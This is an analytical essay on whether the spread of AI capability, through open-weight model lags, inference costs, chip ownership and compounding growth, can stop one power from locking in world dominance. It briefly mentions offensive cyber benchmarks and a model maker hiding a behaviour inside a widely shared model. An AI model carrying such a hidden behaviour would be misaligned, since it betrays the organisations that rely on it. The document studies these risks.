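In this world, invasion fails, no new technology arrives to favour new values, and AI police do not join coups. Rulers might live indefinitely, though that alone would probably matter less than people expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. The main remaining threat to a regime is the example of its neighbours, which would affect only states whose citizens could look abroad and could still become dissatisfied.

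The borders, each state's share of the world's resources and the absence of a world government would all be permanent, and so would any regime that wanted to be. Much else could still change. A state could fix everything except the results of its elections, so its laws and values might change for as long as it lasted. States could trade, make treaties, and accept each other's emigrants if both sides allowed it. How much could still change would depend mostly on which governments were in power when the borders froze.

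Twenty permanent states would be less likely than one hegemon to put the whole world under monstrous rule, but more likely to include at least one monstrous regime. Suppose that any regime able to make itself permanent has a 10% chance of being monstrous, and that the twenty states' chances are independent. A hegemon would then bring a 10% risk that the whole world lived under monstrous rule. With twenty states, that risk is practically zero, but the chance of a world with no monstrous regime falls from 90% to 12%. On average, two of the twenty would be monstrous, and no outside power could rescue the people living under them. The expected share of the world under monstrous rule is 10% either way.

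A hegemon may be less likely to rule well than the ruler of a smaller state. MacAskill thinks that people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. But the rulers of smaller states can have the same traits, and defence-dominance would protect them too.

MacAskill also argues that any dictatorship gives up the gains from trade between moral views. Suppose one state cares most about ending animal farming, and another cares most about its holy places, some of which lie in the first state's territory. The first could protect those sites if the second closed its farms, and each might gain more by its own standards than it gave up. A ruler who imposes a single set of values has no one to make such bargains with. AI-enforced treaties could lock in a world of many powers, but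 they could also improve it by making these bargains safer.

Trade has limits here. States with nearly identical values would have little to exchange, and a people's suffering would end only if some other state cared enough to offer something in return for ending it. A cruel ruler who knew others cared might even create suffering to win concessions for stopping it.

On balance, twenty states look better than a hegemon that won by force, mainly because one bad ruler could not ruin everything. A world government that stayed open to correction might do better than either, since it could rescue people who would be left without help if borders were frozen. But no one knows how to guarantee that it would stay open.

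The premise that permanent rule requires dominance is therefore plausible for rule by one power, but not for lock-in in general. Diffusion could at most prevent a single ruler. It could not stop the surviving powers from making their division of the world permanent, and if it helped weak states defend themselves, it might make that outcome more likely. It could still affect how many powers shared in the division and how much each received.

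## How far AI capability had spread by late 2026

If the surviving powers could make their division of the world permanent, it would matter how many of them had strong AI at the time. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones on most published measures. Anyone with a bank card could rent access to these open-weight models, but far fewer organisations could run the largest ones on their own machines.

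### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months and about 7 points.

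Epoch calculated the newer figure by taking the highest-scoring open model available on each day and finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

Epoch's test is generous to open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had been released five months earlier. On scores alone, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release. But its plausible range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so the test could treat it as level with closed models that scored somewhat higher. When Epoch instead required the open model to have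 the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The lag also depends on what the benchmark measures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall it performed like GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, but on cyber tasks it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for open models on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

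*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026), reports an even shorter lag for GLM-5.2. The model scored 51 on the commercial Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders passed the follower's present level, not how far they have gone since. If a closed developer released a model ten times better tomorrow, the lag in months would not change.

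Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Epoch thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. Private tests could also be biased against open models, because testers often rent the models from outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its scores.

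*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in models' ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks by themselves. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

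AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models of January to September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model can stall on them either by losing track of a long plan or by lacking hacking skill. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

AISI did not predict that the gap between open and closed models would keep shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and it could not tell from its results whether open models would repeat them. In October, Epoch found that the leading open model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A study of 291 cyber tasks, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*,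 found a lag of 5.7 months. These tests differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since July, but they give little reason to think that it is closing quickly.

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Epoch notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable systems, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer by an unknown amount. The comparisons also do not show whether a rival that is months behind can still resist a consolidator.

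### What a fixed capability costs

Sellers of hosted AI charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Two models can use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job, so token prices alone don't show which is cheaper to use. AISI's tests pair each open model with an older closed model of similar cyber ability, and compare both the cost of using 100 million tokens and the cost of solving a task.

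| Open model and the closed model it resembles | 100 million tokens | One task that both always solve |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

Someone who switched from Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, would pay about 71 times less per token but only about 45 times less per solved task, probably because V4-Pro used around 1.6 times as many tokens to solve the same problems. GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 per token but only 40% as much per solved task, probably because it used about a quarter fewer tokens.

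The price of a finished task is closer to what a user cares about than the price of its tokens. But AISI could calculate it only for tasks that both models solved every time, which are presumably the easier ones. A model that always fails at a task has no price for finishing it, however cheap its tokens are. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models on other companies' servers.

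Prices have not fallen as much for open models close to the frontier. In January 2025, Epoch described DeepSeek's R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) contrasts R1 with K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 and did not price as a discount substitute. Running K3 through every test in the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437.

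### The cost of running Kimi K3

K3 is a good test of who can use a near-frontier model without depending on a host. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most tests.

Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits (half a byte) each. At that size, all 2.8 trillion would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes by Willison's count, partly because Moonshot left some parts of the model out of the four-bit compression, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips. Four-bit formats also need extra numbers to scale the compressed ones. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal AI computer, allows 900 gigabytes for the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro,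 or 4.5 bits each.

K3's weights form 896 groups called experts. The model selects only 16 of them for each token, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. This greatly reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts and fetching them from ordinary storage would be slow.

Moonshot's K3 model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, calculates that this would take 19 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. H100s can hold four-bit weights but cannot calculate with them directly, so they lose much of the speed. DigitalOcean recommends at least eight of the newer B300s, or the AMD equivalent, and several machines for serious use. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators with very fast connections between them.

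An eight-chip B300 machine sold for roughly $300,000 to $350,000 in 2026, according to the website AI Tech Connect, though this is only a rough guide. At that price, sixty-four chips would cost $2.4 million to $2.8 million, not counting high-speed networking, the building or staff. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* measured how quickly different chips run that model on coding work. The cost was $0.10 per million tokens on B300 chips and $0.08 on a rack of 72 linked chips of a related type. At the measured speeds, those prices imply that running eight B300s around the clock costs about $150,000 a year, and running the rack costs about $1.5 million. The cost per token would be much higher if the machines stood idle most of the time.

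A bank, a large university or a government ministry could easily afford the minimum, and a middle-sized state could afford many racks if someone would sell them. Hobbyists and small charities could not afford the minimum, but they can run smaller models. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less. More efficient designs may also help. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source model from November with 375 billion parameters that led four open-weight rivals on two benchmarks and came second on eight more. At 4.5 bits each, its weights would take about 211 gigabytes and fit on a single B300.

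Most people who use K3 will rent access to it. Willison found seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Having several hosts makes it harder for one company to cut a user off, but at first it did little to lower the price.

### How followers keep up

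Followers can copy what others publish. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), Moonshot released K3's weights along with a detailed technical report and three of the software tools it had used for training. A competitor can study all of this and start from a design that already works.

Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less computation over time. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many, to train GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower on Epoch's index. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and neither estimate is likely to include all the earlier failed experiments. Even so, a gap that large suggests that a follower can get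 close to the previous year's frontier with a fraction of the computation the leader used.

Moonshot claims that K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so it gets more ability from the same amount of computing. Late in development, an early version of K3 itself did most of the team's work on speeding up the low-level code that runs on its chips.

A follower may not even need to train a new model from scratch. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. In its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributed every gain to post-training, the later and usually cheaper stage in which developers refine the base model.

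Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the disputed way of catching up. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Those totals are Anthropic's own and do not measure how much of the companies' progress came from Claude. The gains from better designs and cheaper training would remain even if Anthropic stopped every such account.

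Distillation works only for a developer who already has a strong base model, as Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up*. It also requires a stronger model to learn from. If distillation accounts for much of the progress of open models, their four-to-seven-month lag depends partly on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best systems, which they could stop doing.

Developers have been less open about their training data than about their methods. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. People can run and modify a downloaded model without its training data, but they would find it much harder to rebuild.

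### Who makes the models that people use

Longpre and colleagues also measured how concentrated the open ecosystem is. They obtained weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, counted one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. Automatic software still downloads old models in huge numbers without really using them, so for most comparisons the researchers counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

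Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and international or online groups had 23.8%. Chinese developers had 17.1% and American developers 15.8%. Over the whole period since 2020, the American share was 27.5% and the Chinese share 6.3%.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. The index is 1 if one firm has the whole market and 0.25 if four firms have a quarter each. Longpre and colleagues found that the index for open models was highest at the start, in 2021, when it was about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on whether they counted developers or countries. It dropped sharply after the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022 and thousands of hobbyists began adapting it. The shares of the ten largest developers in the year to August 2025 imply an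 index of about 0.05, the same as if twenty developers had equal shares.

That number makes the ecosystem look more varied than it is. The largest of the ten, with 16.4%, is a community that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. When Longpre and colleagues instead credited downloads to the maker of the original model, developers outside the top twenty still had more than half of them. But they warn that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may be starting a new consolidation.

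The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads are spread across all the models. It is 0 if every model has the same number of downloads and 1 if a single model has them all. Longpre and colleagues studied 2,875 of the most popular models more closely, and these accounted for 49.6% of downloads. If one model in 300 gets half of the downloads, the coefficient must be at least about 0.5. The true figure is higher, because downloads are also unequal among the top models and among the rest.

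Downloads are a poor measure of power. The most popular recent models include image generators, a chatbot with half a billion parameters and a repackaged copy of a video generator. DeepSeek-R1, the closest of these to the frontier of its time, had 2.8% of downloads. A single download might serve one student or a hosting company's million customers.

The market for hosted AI is much more concentrated. According to Kostanyan, three providers handle 88% of US enterprise use, which matches a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Even if the three split their 88% equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 0.26. The 88% figure covers only hosted interfaces, so it misses companies that run downloaded models on their own chips. It also covers only American firms, not companies in China or India.

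### Closed successors and stricter licences

Some developers known for open weights have kept the weights of newer models private. Meta let anyone download its Llama models but withheld the weights of Muse Spark when it released the model in April 2026. Alibaba published the weights of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch lists two later ones, Qwen3-Max and the more capable Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through a hosted interface.

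Moonshot still publishes its models' weights, but under stricter conditions. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The K3 licence also requires any company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially, if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

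These terms mostly affect the large hosts through which others would access K3, since the licence exempts governments and firms that run the model for their own staff. The licence is also only a legal restriction, and a state preparing to resist a would-be world ruler would probably ignore it.

Alderson argues that free models keep the price of closed ones down, as generic drugs do for patented ones. He fears that within a year or so most of the best open models will have no open successors. He expects that a handful of companies would then share the market, and that China might merge its laboratories into one or two. DeepSeek is an exception, since its licences have become more permissive, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. Strong new open models kept arriving through the autumn of 2026, so his fear had not yet come true.

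The evidence that developers are waiting longer before releasing weights is weaker. Moonshot began selling access to K3 in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. A wait of less than two weeks hardly affects a rival already months behind. Alibaba's habit of offering some models through its own service first is a bigger concern, because it may never release their weights.

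## Whether a rival that lags behind can still resist

A rival that runs the best open-weight model is using AI that the leaders passed four to seven months earlier. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a job requires absolute capability, which is what an actor can do, or relative capability, which is how well it does against an opponent. Finding a flaw in a program and designing a working drone are examples of absolute capability. A model that can find a given flaw today will still find it next year, however much the leader improves. But a rival can get better at defending its networks every month and still lose more of them if the attacker improves faster.

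Ways of blocking a consolidator differ in how much they depend on relative and absolute capability. Replacing a consolidator means beating it, so relative capability decides the outcome. Deterrence requires an absolute amount, enough to do unacceptable harm, but it fails if the leader learns to block that harm. Exposure takes little capability when the work is writing or translating a report, but much more when the report has to get past a censor with better AI. Someone trying to escape can use a sound cipher to hide a message from a far stronger opponent, but whether they can hide from that opponent's cameras and drones depends on relative capability.

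### Why falling costs do not close the gap

Cheaper training raises everyone's absolute capability but may not change their relative positions. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. An actor that spends *i* dollars on training compute gets an AI model with performance *p* = *f*(*i*). Compute efficiency, *f*, combines how much computation a dollar buys with how much performance that computation yields, and both improve over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

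When *f* improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

Suppose that a new ability costs $1 billion to train today and that the price falls to a tenth every two years. The company Mosaic's 2022 claim to have matched OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 at a tenth of the price implies about that rate. A developer with $10 million gets the ability after four years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 gets it after ten. By then, $1 billion buys a training run that would cost $100 trillion at today's prices.

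In the model, the biggest spender reaches each new ability first and may be the only one to have it for a while. Pilz and colleagues think the real gap has been wider, because leaders raised their spending faster than everyone else and stopped publishing their best methods. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. A leader can narrow the gap by publishing its weights.

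Followers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no lead in that task is worth having now. But in zero-sum contests a tiny lead can matter a lot, as when one trading program is slightly faster than another. A struggle for power looks more like trading than like reading digits, though parts of it, such as keeping a message secret, may have ceilings.

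### What a few months are worth

A lag matters more when the leader is improving faster. If capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). This formula applies only to measures that can double, such as the length of the tasks a system can finish.

| Capability doubles every | Lead worth 4 months | Lead worth 7 months |
|---|---|---|
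| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The study of 291 cyber tasks that The Decoder described put the doubling time at six months and the lag of open models at 5.7 months, which implies that the leading models were a little under twice as capable. A state with enough people could probably cope with an opponent twice as good at hacking if it kept its most important systems off the internet, but it is hard to say the same of an opponent 128 times as good.

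The last row of the table matters because AI may speed up AI research. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader could extend its lead by using its own models to develop better chips and algorithms. An early Kimi K3 helped its own developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute saw jumps in two closed models in April, which both suggest that this could happen. But K3's developer is itself a follower, so followers can also use AI for research.

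Other evidence suggests that the leaders' advantage is not yet growing quickly. The average lag on Epoch's index had grown by only about a month, and the lag in cyber tasks had shrunk. Research also needs chips for experiments, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, though better software could outpace that. None of these public measures is close to doubling every month, but they exclude laboratories' unreleased models, where an acceleration would probably appear first.

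The table also assumes the lag in months stays the same when progress speeds up. If people do the copying at their usual pace, the follower falls further behind in capability each month. If the follower's own AI does the copying, the lag in months could shrink.

### A thousand copies against one

Even with no lag and identical weights, an actor with 100,000 accelerators can run a thousand times as many copies of a model as an actor with 100. With a model the size of K3, which needs 19 H100 chips, the smaller actor could run five copies and the larger more than 5,000.

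The advantage of running more AI copies depends on whether the work can be split among them. Searching a million files for security flaws can be split almost perfectly, so a job that takes an actor with 5,000 copies one day takes an actor with five copies about 2.7 years. Other work, such as a negotiation or a chemistry experiment, has steps that must wait for earlier ones. If a tenth of a job can't be split up, 5,000 copies finish it less than three times as fast as five copies do. A small state might therefore keep up in planning or diplomacy while falling far behind in repetitive work. But much of what an actor trying to consolidate power would want to do is repetitive, including watching people, writing propaganda and trying millions of ways into a network.

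A thousandfold difference in chips is realistic. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, compares the 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 with the hundreds at leading universities.

### Who has the chips

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, and about 18% everywhere else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

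China is far behind in making its own AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Smuggling has made up some of the difference. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s reached China illegally through 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

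Ownership within the industry is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even famous laboratories mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of this compute. A bank that runs an open model on a rented server also relies on hardware it doesn't own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google almost certainly have the three largest clouds for AI.

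However, the companies at the frontier do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's median figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million, which would make the five companies' share 38%. The rest are used to choose advertisements, generate images, run smaller developers' models and do many other tasks.

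This spare capacity might not last. Epoch illustrates this with a scenario in which the two fastest-growing laboratories start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch doesn't predict this, since the chip industry may be unable to supply that much compute, but a rival that planned to buy its chips later would be competing with these laboratories for them.

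### Free models on rented machines

If a few companies own the chips, publishing a model's weights gives users only part of what they need. Widder, West and Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 working paper that NTIA quotes, that compute is a significant barrier to reusing "even the most maximally 'open' AI systems" because training a large model and running it for the general public are both so expensive. They also pointed out that technology companies that once fought open-source software now often embrace it, since it lets them set the industry's standards and benefit from other people's unpaid work.

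The argument is strongest for anyone who wants to train a successor or serve millions of people. A ministry running a model for its own staff has a much smaller problem, since eight suitable chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Similarly, in commercial markets, NTIA thinks open weights are unlikely to change much among the developers of the most advanced models, but expects more competition among the companies that build products on them. It also warns that open weights might make the market look more competitive than it is.

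Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument about compute in August 2026, when he replied on X to critics who accused Anthropic of wanting only one or a few companies to survive. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Amodei denied this but said AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models take so much compute to train and serve. He thinks open models only partly address the problem, since they need compute too. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, answered that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise. Sacks may be right, but this doesn't answer Amodei's point, because publishing weights doesn't change who has the chips.

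### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Even a modest lead in AI and chips could matter a lot if it compounds. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He does not consider military intervention, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

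Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If AGI also automated physical work, that could change, because a country could turn its output into AI systems and robots that would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy, so a small lead would widen, as Buterin feared a lead between AI systems might. Davidson's equation for this is *Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, the first would have 86% once its output had grown tenfold, and 98% once it had grown a hundredfold. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

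Davidson then considers trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so if the United States, which now produces 25% of world output, went alone, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A 25% share can't itself rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight takes it from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

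No country is self-sufficient, however, and making advanced chips without trade would be especially hard. Davidson replies that if a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have the largest share. If its economy were doubling every year or faster, the leader might think dominance was worth the loss. It could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

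The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can copy it by training on the outputs of its models, taking its robots apart or hiring its engineers. The leader's own companies would also help it spread. American AI firms would compete to sell their systems to German manufacturers, who already have factories and workers. Those manufacturers would build many of the new machines in Germany, and the machines would then build others there. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop this. He thinks a group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, or a bloc of allies might extend the existing controls on chip exports.

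This is good support for the counterweight argument, but only if the leader lets its companies sell to other countries. Diffusion slows the leader because those companies want customers, and a leader trying to consolidate power is the kind that would forbid the sales. Much more than model weights would also have to spread. A country that could download every American model but could not buy or copy American robots would still fall behind.

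Davidson also asks whether the winners would fear becoming the next losers. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and never start. He finds this objection weak for a single country, whose government could stop a faction from breaking away, and for allies who share an ideology.

In a discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that copying would be too slow to help. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, human engineers abroad would still need months to take a product apart and understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answers that the followers would have AI too, and that copying is easier than inventing. The commenter agrees that this would help if the followers' AI were nearly as good, but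 does not expect it to be.

Davidson estimates that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead could give the leader an advantage of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, or perhaps a thousand times as many researchers who think four times faster and are also much smarter. With a gap that large, he finds it plausible that Germany could not catch up by using Chinese AI. But he expects rapid gains from software alone to run out eventually. If building factories then took many more years, followers with equally good AI would have time to recover. A commenter expects the factories to be built too quickly for that. Nobody knows who is right, because the answer depends on how quickly robots could build more robots, and no economy yet works that way.

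Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of machines would need nine doublings to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns, since 2⁹ is 512. With a nine-month head start, it would have to double its machines every month. Davidson originally estimated that machines would double about once a year soon after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later decided that its chances were better, because gains from software would give it better AI than it had at the start.

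A leader could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to take resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson points out that without new territory, a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. But if the leader took 90% of the solar system's resources while it had 90% of the world economy, catching up on technology would no longer help the others.

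### When being good enough is enough

A rival that lags behind can still resist when it only needs to reach a certain level of capability, not match the leader. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this objection to Davidson in the same discussion. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. He argues that as long as a state's nuclear weapons can survive an attack and be used afterwards, a richer opponent has little power over it.

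Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. Another reply is that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to destroy or intercept the weapons. Suppose a state can launch 200 warheads and the leader's defences stop each one independently 99% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 87%. If the defences stop each one 99.9% of the time, the chance falls to 18%. An arsenal that was once large enough to resist the leader can therefore become too small as the leader's defences improve.

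Nuclear deterrence also depends little on the spread of AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and downloading an AI model does not give another state the bomb. Deterrence would not stop a leader from taking most of the solar system unless its rivals were willing to start a nuclear war over it.

Almost anyone can encrypt a message strongly enough to stop a far more powerful opponent from guessing the key. An attacker without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit doubles the number to try, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Having a thousand times as many chips gives an opponent an advantage worth about ten bits, which the sender can cancel by using a slightly longer key, with almost no extra computation. This protects a dissident on a cheap laptop as well as a ministry. But an opponent can get around the cipher if the police take the laptop or a better hacker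 reads the message before the laptop encrypts it. A much more capable AI might also find a mathematical shortcut, since nobody has proved that the common ciphers are unbreakable.

Repairing software lies somewhere between encryption and an open contest. Open weights help directly here, because a defender can use its model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, and a fixed flaw stays fixed whatever the leader's model can do. The defender is still exposed to flaws that only the leader can find. If its model is four months behind, it will find those flaws about four months later, and by then the leader will have found new ones. The defender becomes safe only if the flaws run out, which is plausible for a small program that rarely changes but much less so for an operating system that adds new code every week. A state could therefore keep its most critical systems small and simple.

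Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to build defensive tools for everyone else, which would close the four-month window against criminals with weaker AI. But a state that relied on those tools to keep out the leader itself would have to trust the leader to report every flaw it found.

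## Whether many users of a few shared models are independent actors

Many users of AI depend on somebody else for it, including any state that defends its networks with the leader's tools. Suppose a thousand organisations oppose a consolidator and all rely on the same three models. The counterweight argument works only if they are independent, so it matters whether they count as a thousand rivals or as three.

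The users' independence depends on what they share and whom they oppose. Two ministries that use the same model may make the same mistakes or inherit a behaviour that its maker hid in it. If they also rent the same servers, one company can cut off both at once. An Indian ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own computers has little to fear from an American order to withdraw service, but it has more reason to worry if China is the one consolidating power.

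### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the paper looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

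Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. But accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, rivals will have less varied models to choose from as models improve.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the employers instead used randomly chosen language models, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Similarly, multiplying together each of 20 rivals' chances of failing to stop a consolidator could greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail, because rivals that use similar models may fail together.

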